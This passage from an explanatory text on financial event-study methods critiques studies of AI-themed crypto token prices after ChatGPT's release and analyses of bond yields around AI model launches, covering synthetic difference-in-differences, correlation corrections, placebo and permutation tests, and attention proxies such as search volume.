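The placebo method also assumes that treated and control assets are equally noisy, as *Small Samples and Short Panels* (2026) points out. This would be a poor assumption for AI tokens. In Saggu and Ante's data, the daily returns of the 16 AI tokens had a standard deviation of 9.2%, compared with 4.5% for the 15 controls, so a placebo standard error could easily be half as large as it should be.

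Arkhangelsky and colleagues tested all three methods on simulated data based on US wages and countries' economic growth. The 95% confidence intervals for SDID contained the true effect in 90% to 97% of cases, but in some settings those for plain difference-in-differences did so in fewer than half. Most simulations had 50 units, of which at most 10 were treated, so a study with more treated assets than controls is well outside that range.

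### The reported effect of ChatGPT

Saggu and Ante used two lists of AI tokens. The narrow list has 16 tokens from the "artificial intelligence" category of the listing site CoinGecko, and the broad list has 86 from the "AI and Big Data" category of its competitor CoinMarketCap. Their controls were the 15 or 85 largest other tokens, excluding stablecoins, whose prices are tied to a currency such as the dollar. They also excluded tokens with incomplete data or less than $20,000 in daily trading. As an alternative, they compared the AI tokens with two S&P indexes of small and medium-sized crypto assets. The data run from 1 October 2022 to 31 January 2023.

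| AI tokens | Controls | Plain estimate, one month | SDID, one month | Plain estimate, two months | SDID, two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 large tokens | 8.5% | 11.2% | 32.1% | 36.4% |
| 16 | Ex-LargeCap index | 15.6% | 15.6% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| 16 | Ex-MegaCap index | 14.0% | 14.0% | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| 86 | 85 large tokens | 1.6% | 5.7% | 7.5% | 11.1% |
| 86 | Ex-LargeCap index | 4.0% | 4.0% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
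| 86 | Ex-MegaCap index | 2.4% | 2.4% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The SDID estimates for the narrow list, including those adjusted for trading volume and market value, range from 10.7% to 15.6% after one month and from 35.5% to 41.3% after two.

The one-month effect is much less certain than the two-month one. Against the 15 large tokens, the one-month effect is 1.7 times its standard error, while the two-month effect is 3.9 times. Both ratios may be too high, because the bootstrap treats each token as independent evidence. *Testing for Herding in Artificial Intelligence–Themed Cryptocurrencies Following the Launch of ChatGPT* (Ballis and Anastasiou, 2023) found that investors in AI tokens tended to copy one another when prices fell. If they also did so when prices rose, one wave of buying may have lifted most of the 16 tokens.

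The broad list shows smaller gains, which makes sense if many of its tokens have little to do with AI. It includes 14 of the 16 narrow-list tokens. If those 14 gained 36.4% on average in two months, the other 72 gained only about 6% on average, since the average for the whole list is 11.1%.

### Ten tokens and a Bitcoin benchmark

Lennart Ante also co-wrote an ordinary event study of the same launch, *The ChatGPT effect on AI-themed cryptocurrencies* (Ante and Demir, 2024). The study started with the 15 tokens in CoinGecko's AI category in December 2022 and kept the 10 with enough trading. It estimated a market model over 100 days, with Bitcoin as the market.

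The tokens' average abnormal return was 2.7% on launch day. The cumulative abnormal return was 18.3% after one week and 41.7% after two, and nine of the ten tokens had gained. More than half of the two-week total came on 9 December, when the average abnormal return was 22.6%. Ante and Demir note that worldwide searches for ChatGPT reached a temporary peak around then.

Ante and Demir's market model has a serious problem, because the AI tokens' average beta is only 0.04. The tokens' correlations with Bitcoin are all close to zero, although most crypto assets tend to move with it. Ante and Demir call this surprising and conclude that AI tokens may form a separate market.

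A data error is more likely. The paper's table puts Bitcoin's largest daily gain between July and December 2022 at 15.5% and its largest fall at 10.2%. In November, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, Bitcoin fell by about 15% in one day and recovered about 10% the next, so the signs appear to be reversed. Sorting the Bitcoin prices from newest to oldest and the token prices from oldest to newest would reverse the signs of Bitcoin's returns and pair each token's return with Bitcoin's return on the wrong day, which would explain the missing correlation.

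The error probably matters little for the two weeks after the launch, because Bitcoin rose only about 1% between 28 November and 12 December, according to Saggu and Ante's figures. The estimation window matters more. It runs from early August to mid-November, so it includes the FTX crash, which lowers the model's α. The average abnormal return on 9 December was 22.6%, but an equally weighted index of the ten tokens never rose by more than 22.2% in a day, so the model must have predicted a fall of at least 0.4% for that day. If it predicted the same fall every day for two weeks, that would add about 5 percentage points to the total. Without those points, the gain would be roughly 36%.

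This is hard to reconcile with the 11.2% that Saggu and Ante report for the first month, because all ten tokens are among their 16. Perhaps the ten lost much of their gain in the second half of December, or the other six did badly. The two studies also measure the gain differently.

### What an effect of 0.36 means

Saggu and Ante say that their outcome is the daily log return, the change in the logarithm of the price. Ciccia (2024), in *A Short Note on Event-Study Synthetic Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, shows how to break an SDID estimate down into separate effects for each period after the event, which average to the overall effect. With daily returns as the outcome, an effect of 0.36 would therefore mean an extra log return averaging about 36% a day. After two months, the AI tokens would have outgrown the controls by a factor of several billion.

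Their summary statistics rule this out. Over the 125 days in the data, the AI tokens had an average daily return of 0.0094, compared with 0.0013 for the 15 controls. The AI tokens therefore gained about 1.0 more than the controls in log terms (0.0081 × 125). At these average returns, an AI token would have ended at about 3.2 times its starting price and a control at about 1.2 times.

The outcome was probably the cumulative log return since the start of the data. If so, the estimated effect is the AI tokens' average lead over the comparison group after the launch, relative to their lead before it. An average lead of 0.11 in the first month and 0.36 over both months implies about 0.61 in the second month. That fits a lead that grew from roughly zero at the launch to about 1.0 at the end. Saggu and Ante also describe a gap between the groups that widened for two months, as a chart of cumulative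 returns would show.

They might instead have estimated a daily effect and added it up. In that case, the launch would account for only 0.36 of the total lead of 1.0, and the AI tokens would have had to gain about 0.3 on the controls before ChatGPT came out. That conflicts with Saggu and Ante's finding that the two groups had moved closely together until then.

If the outcome was cumulative, the widely quoted figures are not price increases over one and two months, and the AI tokens' lead at the end of January was much larger than 36%. *The launch of ChatGPT* (Ante, 2023) nevertheless calls the estimates "price hikes". CoinGecko also misreports the study, saying that its AI tokens gained 10.7% in the first month and 35.5% in the following one. The 35.5% covers both months, and both figures are relative to other tokens.

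The choice of outcome also affects what the method can correct. The fixed difference α_i removes any steady gap in growth between two tokens if the outcome is daily returns, but only a constant gap in level if it is cumulative returns. Suppose AI tokens outperformed the controls by 0.2 percentage points a day both before and after the launch. Their average lead over the next 60 days would be about 6 points higher than on launch day, and plain difference-in-differences would count that whole increase as an effect of the launch. SDID avoids this only if some combination of controls was rising as fast as the AI tokens.

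The dates contain a smaller inconsistency. Saggu and Ante report 66 days after the launch, but there are 63 from 30 November to 31 January. If the data run to 3 February, they include three extra days of a rally in AI assets.

### Why the highest estimates are plain ones

The highest figures, 15.6% and 41.3%, come from comparing the AI tokens with a single S&P index. In these comparisons, SDID gives exactly the same results as plain difference-in-differences, because the lone control always has a weight of 1 and the time weights are equal. The time weights are equal because the constant λ₀ can absorb any difference between the control's earlier and later values. Any set of time weights therefore fits perfectly, and the tiny penalty selects equal ones.

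The synthetic weights therefore don't make the upper end of the reported range any more reliable. Its standard errors are also too small, because the index is the only control and has to appear in every bootstrap sample. The samples reflect how much the AI tokens differ from one another, but not how much the index could have moved by chance.

The index results still help show whether small tokens in general did well. The largest tokens, such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, are a poor match for the mostly small AI tokens, and SDID can only partly correct for this. Because its weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, the weighted controls can never respond more strongly to the market than the most sensitive control. If AI tokens respond 1.5 times as strongly as the weighted controls, a general crypto rally that raises those controls by 30% would add 15 percentage points to the estimate.

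The S&P indexes exclude the largest assets, so if smaller tokens in general had rallied, the estimates should have been lower against these indexes than against the 15 large tokens. For the narrow list, they were higher. A rally confined to very small tokens could still explain part of the effect, because the indexes include only assets that meet minimum size and trading requirements.

### Adjusting for market value

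Saggu and Ante also adjusted for trading volume and market value. For the narrow list, this changed the plain two-month estimates completely and the SDID estimates hardly at all:

| Adjusted for | Plain estimate | SDID |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.1% | 36.4% |
| Trading volume | 17.7% | 35.6% |
| Market value | −4.6% | 36.3% |
| Both | −5.3% | 35.5% |

The plain estimates do not show that the effect was absent, nor do the SDID estimates show that it is very robust. A token's market value is its price multiplied by the number of tokens in circulation. If the launch raises the price by 30%, the market value also rises by 30%, and adjusting for it removes the effect that the study is trying to measure. We should therefore expect a plain estimate near zero even if ChatGPT had doubled the price of every AI token.

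Trading volume has a milder version of the same problem. Investors who became interested in AI tokens traded them more, so higher volume may have been part of the launch's effect. *Difference in Differences with Time-Varying Covariates* (Caetano, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) develops methods for cases like this, in which the treatment can change the variables a researcher wants to adjust for. A simpler solution is to choose controls whose market value and volume were similar to those of the AI tokens before the launch.

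The stable SDID estimates are stranger. Before comparing the assets, the software multiplies each variable by an estimated coefficient and subtracts the result from the outcome. If the outcome is a cumulative return and the coefficient on market value is close to 1, this should leave almost nothing. The estimate moves only from 36.4% to 36.3%, which suggests that the coefficient was close to zero and the adjustment did very little. Clarke and colleagues warn that the default procedure can stop before it finds the best coefficients when the variables have very large values, though that may not have happened here. In any case, the adjusted SDID results should not count as a successful robustness check of the original estimate.

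### Which tokens were on the lists, and when

Saggu and Ante do not say when they took the lists from the two sites. Ante and Demir report that CoinGecko's AI category had 15 tokens in December 2022, 10 of which traded enough to include. Saggu and Ante applied the same minimum of $20,000 in daily trading to the same category and got 16 tokens, including all 10 of those. They almost certainly used a later list with at least one new token on it. Others probably passed the trading minimum only after interest in AI had increased.

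A later list makes the effect look larger if a listing site is more likely to add a token after its price has risen. Suppose 10 original tokens gained 20% on average, and the site then added 6 that had gained 60%. The average would rise to 35%, and nearly half of that would come from adding tokens that had already risen. Requiring complete data can also inflate the estimate, because it excludes tokens that failed during the period. The choice of controls may instead make the estimate too small. If Saggu and Ante ranked them by market value at the end of January, they picked tokens that had recently done well.

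Some of the controls may also have benefited from ChatGPT. The group of 85 includes Render, the token of a network that rents out graphics processors, which many investors now regard as an AI token. One such token has little effect in a large group. If all 85 had equal weight and Render's price doubled, the estimated effect would fall by just over 1 percentage point. None of the 15 controls for the narrow list is obviously an AI token.

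Saggu and Ante matched 16 AI tokens with 15 controls and 86 with 85 because, they write, SDID needs more treated assets than controls. SDID has no such requirement. Clarke and colleagues require more controls than treated assets, but only for placebo standard errors. The theory behind the method also assumes that treated observations make up a small part of the data. Hundreds of other tokens were available, and a larger pool of controls would have given SDID a better chance of finding some that behaved like AI tokens.

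### The FTX collapse in the baseline

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 60-day baseline therefore covers about 40 days before the crash in crypto prices and 20 days after it.

Suppose the controls lost 10 points more than the AI tokens in the crash and never recovered. The AI tokens' average lead over the whole baseline would be 3.3 points, but their lead after the launch would be 10. Plain difference-in-differences would give an effect of 6.7 points even if ChatGPT had done nothing. SDID handles this better because its time weights should favour the last days of November, when prices already reflected the crash. If the weighted baseline lead is 10 points, the estimated effect is zero.

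However, the crash may have distorted the unit weights. Because the method squares the errors, a few days of extreme prices can largely determine which controls fit best. The method may have favored tokens that fell about as much as the AI tokens did because of FTX, but that doesn't mean they would also have risen as much in January. The 15 controls included Solana, which had close ties to FTX. At least one control, probably Solana, lost about 42% in a single day.

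Part of the later rise in AI tokens may also have been a recovery, if they had fallen too far in November. The controls gained about 18% over the whole period, even though Saggu and Ante describe the time after the launch as a bear market. Repeating the analysis with a baseline that ends in October, and again with one that starts after the crash, would show how much the FTX collapse affects the result.

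### How much of the effect remains

AI tokens clearly did better than other crypto assets after ChatGPT's release. The best evidence comes from Ante and Demir's ten tokens, because the list dates from within about a month of the launch. The tokens gained roughly 36% in two weeks, far more than any plausible adjustment for Bitcoin's movements. The evidence would be more convincing if less of that gain had come on 9 December. A researcher would have to check for other crypto or AI news that day before attributing the jump to ChatGPT.

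The two-month estimate of 36.4% also points to a real gain, but it is probably the AI tokens' average lead over the comparison group rather than a price increase. Hindsight in the choice of tokens may also have inflated it. The effect of ChatGPT's release alone must be smaller. If the outcome was cumulative, about five-sixths of the two-month average comes from the second month, when AI stocks soared and BuzzFeed and C3.ai announced plans to use OpenAI's technology. ChatGPT helped cause that excitement, so some of the later gain is an indirect effect of the launch, but comparing AI tokens with other tokens cannot show how much.

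## Testing whether the price move could be chance

If one wave of buying raises the price of every AI token, the tokens' returns are not independent evidence. The same is true of any assets that a single launch moves on the same day. If investors worry about software and sell the shares of 135 software companies together, the researcher has 135 returns but little more information than one return would give.

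### How correlation shrinks a sample

Let σ² be the variance of each company's abnormal return (the square of its standard deviation), N the number of companies, and ρ the average correlation between pairs of companies. The variance of the mean abnormal return is then:

Var(mean) = (σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the returns are independent, the average correlation ρ is zero and only σ²/N remains. A test that wrongly assumes independence understates the standard error by a factor of √(1 + (N − 1) × ρ), as Kothari and Warner (2006) point out in *Econometrics of Event Studies*. For 135 companies, the number in Sharma's study of the Claude Cowork plugins, and an average correlation of 0.3, the factor is √(1 + 134 × 0.3), or about 6.4.

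| Average correlation | Standard error too small by a factor of | Independent companies that would be as informative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 135 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 6.4 | 3 |

Suppose the companies' abnormal returns on the day of a launch average −2%, with a standard deviation of 4%. If the returns are independent, the standard error is 0.34% and the t-statistic is −5.8, which would be very strong evidence that the fall wasn't chance. If each pair of returns has a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 2.2% and the t-statistic is −0.9, so the fall could easily be chance. Adding another thousand companies would hardly lower that standard error.

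A correlation of 0.3 is high for an ordinary day. Kolari and Pynnönen, in *Event-Study Methodology*, cite an average of 0.04 for the daily returns of US companies in the same industry, after a market model has removed the market's movements. The correlation could be much higher in a sector-wide sell-off, especially if the researcher subtracts only the return of a broad index. But even with a correlation of only 0.05 among 100 companies, Kolari and Pynnönen calculate that a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so more than 40% of the time.

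### Corrections for a shared event date

The simplest correction is to treat all the companies as one portfolio. The researcher calculates the portfolio's abnormal return on each day of the estimation window and uses the standard deviation of those returns to judge whether the event-day return is unusually large. If the companies tend to move together, the portfolio fluctuates more, so the standard error is larger. However, if the launch makes investors more uncertain, prices will fluctuate more than they did in the estimation window, and the test will still produce too many false positives.

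Another correction starts from a widely used t-statistic that measures how much abnormal returns differ between companies on the event day, and so allows for higher volatility. Kolari and Pynnönen adjust it for correlation:

adjusted t = t × √((1 − r) / (1 + (N − 1) × r))

Here r is the average correlation between the companies' residuals in the estimation window. The formula includes 1 − r because companies that move together differ less from one another, which makes their returns look less noisy than they are. With 135 companies and an r of 0.3, a t-statistic of 10 shrinks to 1.3. The published version, *Event Study Testing with Cross-sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns* (2010), reports that the portfolio method is less likely to detect a real effect.

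Both methods estimate the correlation from data before the launch, but the event itself can raise it. *Tests for Abnormal Returns in the Presence of Event-Induced Cross-Sectional Correlation* (2017) found such a rise in US shares when the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, and proposed tests that estimate the correlation from the event period.

Comparing more and less exposed companies does not avoid the problem, because similar companies respond to the same news every day. *Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common company characteristics predicted share returns on each day from 1991 to 2021. Standard regressions found a link at the 1% significance level on more than 20% of days. Many researchers cluster standard errors by industry to allow for correlation within industries, but this still typically left significant results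 on more than 10% of days. A regression linking the losses of 135 software companies to their gross margins could therefore find a statistically significant link on a day without a launch.

### Comparing the launch with placebo dates

Cohn and colleagues recommend calculating the same estimate for many earlier days and checking whether the event day stands out. These days serve as placebo dates, on which the launch cannot have had any effect. The p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, is then:

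p = (1 + number of placebo dates with a result at least as extreme) / (1 + number of placebo dates)

The software index fell nearly 4% on 3 February 2026. If that fall is compared with 120 earlier placebo days, including 29 January, when the index fell 8.7%, the p-value is at least 2/121, or 1.7%. Each other placebo day with a fall of 4% or more would add 0.8 percentage points.

Testing against placebo dates requires no assumption about how returns correlate, because the returns on each date already reflect any correlation. However, this makes real effects harder to detect. When Cohn and colleagues added an artificial effect of 0.5% for each standard deviation of a characteristic, the test detected it more than 75% of the time for many characteristics, but only about half the time for company size. Giving less weight to companies whose returns move together improved detection considerably.

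A low p-value for a single launch shows only that the day was unusual. For example, comparing the day of ChatGPT's release with placebo dates cannot separate the effect of the release from that of Jerome Powell's speech the same day. Averaging over many launches reduces the influence of such coincidences.

### Thirty model releases and the bond market

Andrews and Farboodi studied bond yields around each of 30 model release dates. They chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because their models most consistently ranked near the top of the Arena leaderboard, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. They counted only major updates to each developer's flagship models.

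They used bonds to isolate the discount rate. A zero-coupon government bond makes one fixed payment when it matures. If it pays $1 in h years and has an annual yield of y, its price is:

P = 1 / (1 + y)^h

A bond that pays $1 in ten years costs 65.6 cents at a yield of 4.3%. If the yield falls to 4.2%, the price rises to 66.3 cents, so investors must have become willing to pay more today for the same future dollar. With ordinary Treasury bonds, lower expected inflation could also be the reason, since inflation reduces what that dollar will buy. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also studied TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

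The average fall of more than ten basis points at some maturities would be a large response to a single product launch, but bond yields often move that much for other reasons. A yield that typically moves 6 basis points a day moves about 33 over 31 trading days. Averaging over 30 unrelated releases would reduce that typical move to about 6, so an average drop of ten would be some evidence against chance, but not overwhelming evidence.

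### Separating releases that overlap

The releases are not unrelated, because their event windows overlap. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, and the study measures yields over 15 or 30 trading days on each side of a release. A simple average would count many days several times. Andrews and Farboodi instead estimate this regression:

Δy_t = Σ_τ Σ_j α_j × 1{t = τ + j} + ε_t

Δy_t is the change in the yield on day t, τ is a release date, and j is the number of trading days before or after a release. The term 1{t = τ + j} equals 1 if day t is j days from release τ, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient α_j is the average yield change on day j of the window, and the sum of the coefficients is the total change.

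Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two trading days later. In the shorter window, the regression splits the yield change of 7 August into α₀, the usual change on a release day, and α₂, the usual change two days afterwards. This split requires assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. If GPT-5 mattered far more to investors than Claude Opus 4.1, the coefficients mix the two effects and are hard to interpret.

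### Permutation tests within calendar years

With so few releases, Andrews and Farboodi did not rely on standard errors, which are often inaccurate in small samples. They used a permutation test:

1. Draw random trading days as placebo releases, with the same number in each calendar year as in the real list.
2. Run the regression again with these dates and record the total yield change.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, and calculate how rarely the placebo dates give a change as extreme as the real one.

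Each set of placebo dates should have as many dates in each year as there were real releases, because releases became more frequent. If placebo dates were spread evenly across the years and yields happened to drift down during 2025, yields would seem to fall unusually far around the real releases just because a larger share of them were in 2025.

The test treats release dates as if developers had picked them at random within each year. This is doubtful if developers release models in response to one another or avoid days with important economic news. Andrews and Farboodi checked the second possibility by drawing the placebo dates from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and employment reports, technology conferences and Treasury auctions. For the releases that seemed to bring good news about AI progress, the falls in long-term yields were still unusually large compared with moves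 on the placebo dates.

### Time-shift tests

A time-shift test allows for the possibility that developers react to one another. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole series of yields forwards or backwards, so that each release is paired with yields from a different day. If releases and yields are unrelated, the result from the correct alignment should be no more extreme than those from the shifted ones. Andrews and Farboodi took the method from Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, and from Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*. They believe nobody had used it in economics before.

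The test shifts yields by up to 199 trading days in each direction, which gives 399 alignments. If the correct, unshifted alignment has the largest fall of all, Harris proves that the safe one-sided p-value is 1/200. A p-value of 1/399 would be too low because neighbouring alignments give similar results. In the proof, an alignment is a peak if it has the largest fall among all alignments within 199 days of it. Two peaks cannot be less than 200 days apart, so any run of 200 alignments contains at most one. If releases and yields are unrelated, the correct alignment is no more likely to be a peak than any other, so its chance of being one is at most 1 in 200.

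The test assumes that daily yield changes follow the same statistical pattern throughout. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, yields were much more volatile in 2023 than in 2025. The test also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop the eight releases after 7 July 2025. With only 22 releases left and a stricter p-value, the test can easily miss a real effect.

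### Correcting for twelve bond yields

Andrews and Farboodi tested seven Treasury maturities and five TIPS maturities. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Because bond yields move together, the true probability is lower, and multiplying every p-value by 12 to correct for the number of tests would be too strict.

Their correction records only the largest and smallest of the 12 estimated changes, then does the same for each set of placebo dates. The real releases count as significant only if their most extreme result is unusual compared with the most extreme placebo results. This takes account of the correlation between maturities automatically. These are the corrected p-values for all releases and for two groups, based on whether Metaculus forecasters then expected general AI sooner or later:

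| Releases | Permutation, ±15 days | Permutation, ±30 days | Time shift, ±15 days | Time shift, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence that releases in general lower yields is suggestive but not strong. For all 30 releases, only one of the four results passes the usual 5% threshold. The longer window adds more noise, which may explain its weaker results. Andrews and Farboodi note that most of the fall seems to happen within 15 days before a release, and they give this as a reason to prefer the shorter window, but they could only know this after looking at the yields. Doubling the smaller permutation p-value to account for testing both windows gives 0.078.

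The early start of the fall is also hard to interpret. Some outsiders get early access to models, as when the evaluation group METR received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release. It is less clear whether enough bond investors learned about each model two or three weeks early to move such a large market.

### Releases that changed AI forecasts

A disappointing model should not have the same effect as an impressive one, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted releases using a Metaculus question with more than 1,900 participants. The question is when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on knowledge tests. They called a release "faster" if the median forecast moved earlier over the 15 trading days on each side of the release, and "slower" if the forecast moved later.

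Yields fell clearly around the 17 faster releases and did not change significantly around the 13 slower ones. This does not prove that the groups differ, because a real effect can easily go undetected in a small group. A more direct test is to rank all 30 releases by yield change and by forecast revision, then compare the rankings. For 20-year Treasury bonds, the rank correlation is 0.59 in the ±15-day window, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The p-value corrected for all maturities is 0.003. In the ±30-day window, the correlation drops to 0.17 and the corrected p-value rises to 0.441.

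The result of 0.003 probably overstates the evidence. The test assumes that any ordering of the releases was equally likely by chance, but xAI released Grok 4.1 one trading day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Their windows share 29 of 30 daily yield changes and nearly the same forecast revision, so they are nearly one observation counted twice. The time-shift test is more reliable here because it keeps the real dates and groups, and its result of 0.030 for faster releases is the best evidence in the study.

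Several other checks support the fall around faster releases. It appears in 2023, 2024 and 2025 separately, though the estimates for single years are less precise. An earlier version of the study, published in 2025, covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, so adding the 2025 releases was largely a test on new data. Removing any one date changes the result little, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But removing certain combinations of two or three dates makes the result statistically insignificant.

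Yields did not rise around slower releases, which is puzzling. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases were not really bad news. Another Metaculus question asks whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around faster releases and 0.5 points around slower ones. Almost all of this difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast had exceeded 95% by late 2023 and had little room left to rise.

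### What a fall in yields could mean

If the fall is real, it has at least five possible explanations. Andrews and Farboodi began with a simple economy in which everyone shares the same prospects. Consider the annual yield that investors can lock in today for lending over n years, starting ten years from now. In the model it is approximately:

f = b + γ × g + δ − ½ × γ² × n × v

Here g is expected annual consumption growth, and γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. δ is the annual probability of an extreme outcome after which money no longer matters, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance. v is uncertainty about growth, and b covers everything else.

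Greater uncertainty would lower yields more at longer maturities (larger n). Andrews and Farboodi saw no such pattern in TIPS yields, but yields around launches were 0.098 percentage points lower overall than around other dates. With a γ of 2, that difference implies that expected growth fell by 0.049 points, or the probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points.

Lower expected growth would be a strange response to faster AI progress. The size of the falls is also implausible, because 30 releases would lower expected annual growth by a total of 1.47 percentage points unless other news reversed the falls in between.

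A lower chance of extreme outcomes would add up to 2.93 points a year. Investors could have lowered their estimate of that chance if each release reassured them that AI was developing safely, or persuaded them that unlimited abundance was unlikely. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because long-term Treasury bonds gained more than TIPS. Both would become worthless after an extreme outcome, so a change in its probability should move their prices by the same proportion. Treasury bonds may have gained more because investors also came to expect less inflation.

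Unequal gains from AI could lower bond yields even if investors expect AI to speed up growth. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI makes the owners of risky assets richer, while the households that determine the price of safe bonds gain little or see their wages lose value. These households expect to be poorer, so they save more.

A savings glut would arise if wealthy households saved much of their gains and so pushed up the price of safe assets, as in a model of AI booms by Ricardo Caballero. This could happen even if nobody expected a lower income.

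In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose that yields fall around AI model releases because public debt becomes safer. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. Using Congressional Budget Office projections, they estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 70 basis points. Around 17 model releases, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. By their estimate, expected growth would have to rise by little more than 0.01 percentage points per release to explain that fall.

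That is a much more believable change in expectations than the simple model requires. But the cost of insuring against a US government default, which should fall if public debt becomes safer, showed no clear change around the releases. Kung and colleagues also count lower expected inflation as part of the effect, and default insurance would not reflect that. However, lower expected inflation cannot explain why TIPS yields also fell.

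### Open and closed models

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the analysis with a broader list of 47 models released up to August 2025. The list has 24 closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and 23 open ones that anyone can download, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. Treasury yields fell around the closed releases, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose around the open ones. The table shows the change in basis points from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, relative to the general trend, with p-values in brackets.

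| Maturity | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.8 (0.07) | −4.5 (0.50) | 5.3 (0.53) |
| 5 years | −19.8 (below 0.01) | +11.6 (0.13) | 31.4 (below 0.01) |
| 10 years | −19.5 (below 0.01) | +12.8 (0.07) | 32.3 (below 0.01) |
| 30 years | −17.6 (0.01) | +12.8 (0.06) | 30.4 (below 0.01) |

Across all releases, the change was close to zero, so whether AI releases seem to lower yields depends on which developers the researcher includes. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the result was less significant.

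The difference between open and closed models is better established than the rise around open releases. Björkegren randomly divided the release dates into two groups 5,000 times, and few of these divisions produced such a large gap. The gap also appears in windows of 5 and 30 days and after controlling for other economic news. However, it becomes statistically insignificant when some pairs of releases are left out. The rise around open releases is often indistinguishable from zero, for example when the sample includes only 2023 and 2024.

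The p-values in the table are also somewhat too low. Björkegren checked the underlying standard errors with placebo dates and found that 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 91% to 92% of the time. A p-value of 0.06 for open models is therefore weak evidence.

Björkegren also grouped the releases by the model's performance, its distance from the best model of the time and the direction of the Metaculus forecast, and compared open models from Chinese developers with those from other developers. None of these groupings consistently explained the yield changes. Testing five groupings makes a striking result more likely to turn up by chance, but a p-value below 0.01 is still below 0.05 after multiplying it by five to correct for this.

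Overlapping releases are a more serious problem. Meta released the open model Llama 3.3 on 6 December 2024, one day after OpenAI released the closed model o1. The two windows share 30 of 31 trading days, so the pair provides almost no evidence of how the effects of open and closed releases differ. The estimate depends mainly on periods when one kind of release was more common, and anything else that moved yields in those periods could produce the same difference.

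Choosing the dates also takes some judgement. Björkegren dates xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, and Andrews and Farboodi date it to 15 May.

Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast closer and those that pushed it back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. Both findings could be right if faster progress lowers yields for closed models and raises them for open ones, because the effects would cancel out in a mixed sample. Björkegren's estimates fit this pattern but are extremely imprecise.

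If the difference is real, it favours explanations based on who gains from AI. Closed models may concentrate profits in a few companies whose wealthy shareholders save much of them. Open models may lead many more companies to borrow and invest, which would push yields up. The idea that growth makes public debt safer explains the difference less well, because open models should also raise growth.

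Neither sample includes releases from 2026, so they offer a clean test of the prediction that yields fall for closed models and rise for open ones. A researcher would have to fix the list of developers, the window and the dating rules before looking at yields. The dating rules matter for models like Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish 11 days after customers could first use it.

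## Measuring attention with search volume and news sentiment

A permutation test can show that a price move was probably not chance, but not whether investors had revised their forecasts or had simply noticed the asset. Nobody can observe attention directly, so researchers use attention proxies, measurable stand-ins such as search volume or news counts. Each proxy captures a different group of people:

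| Proxy | What it counts | Whose attention | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search volume | Google searches for a company, ticker or topic | The public, including individual investors | Many people search for other reasons |
| Terminal readership | News searches and articles opened on Bloomberg terminals | Mostly professional investors | Bloomberg releases only a coarse score |
| News counts | Articles that mention the asset | Journalists | Investors may not have read them |
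| News tone | Positive and negative language in articles | Journalists, and perhaps their readers | Tone often follows prices |
| Social media | Posts that mention the asset or AI model | Active users of one platform | Many users do not invest |

### Why attention leads to buying

Someone buying a share has thousands to choose from and will probably consider only those they have noticed. Someone selling usually chooses from the few shares they already own. Barber and Odean (2008), in *All That Glitters*, argue that attention therefore leads individual investors to buy more than they sell. Professional investors own more shares, use computers to search for others, and often sell short, so attention should affect them less.

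Barber and Odean tested this with trading records from three brokers and 43 professional money managers. One broker's data covered 78,000 households from 1991 to 1996. On each day, they sorted shares by trading volume relative to the previous year's average and calculated the buy-sell imbalance:

imbalance = (purchases − sales) / (purchases + sales)

The households' imbalance was −18%, or about 41 purchases for every 59 sales, for the tenth of shares with the lowest relative volume. It rose to +29.5%, or about 65 purchases for every 35 sales, for the 5% with the highest. By contrast, the imbalance for managers who looked for cheap shares fell from +35% on the quietest shares to +5% on the busiest.

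The households also bought nearly twice as often as they sold when trading shares that had been among the previous day's worst performers, so good news alone cannot explain their buying. Every purchase needs a seller, so these figures show who bought but don't measure how far the buying moved prices.

### How Google Trends makes its index

Google does not publish the number of searches for a term. Its Google Trends service gives an index from 0 to 100, which deHaan, Lawrence and Litjens (2024), in *Measuring Investor Attention Using Google Search*, write as:

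index on day t = 100 × (s_t / S_t) / (highest value of s / S in the chosen period)

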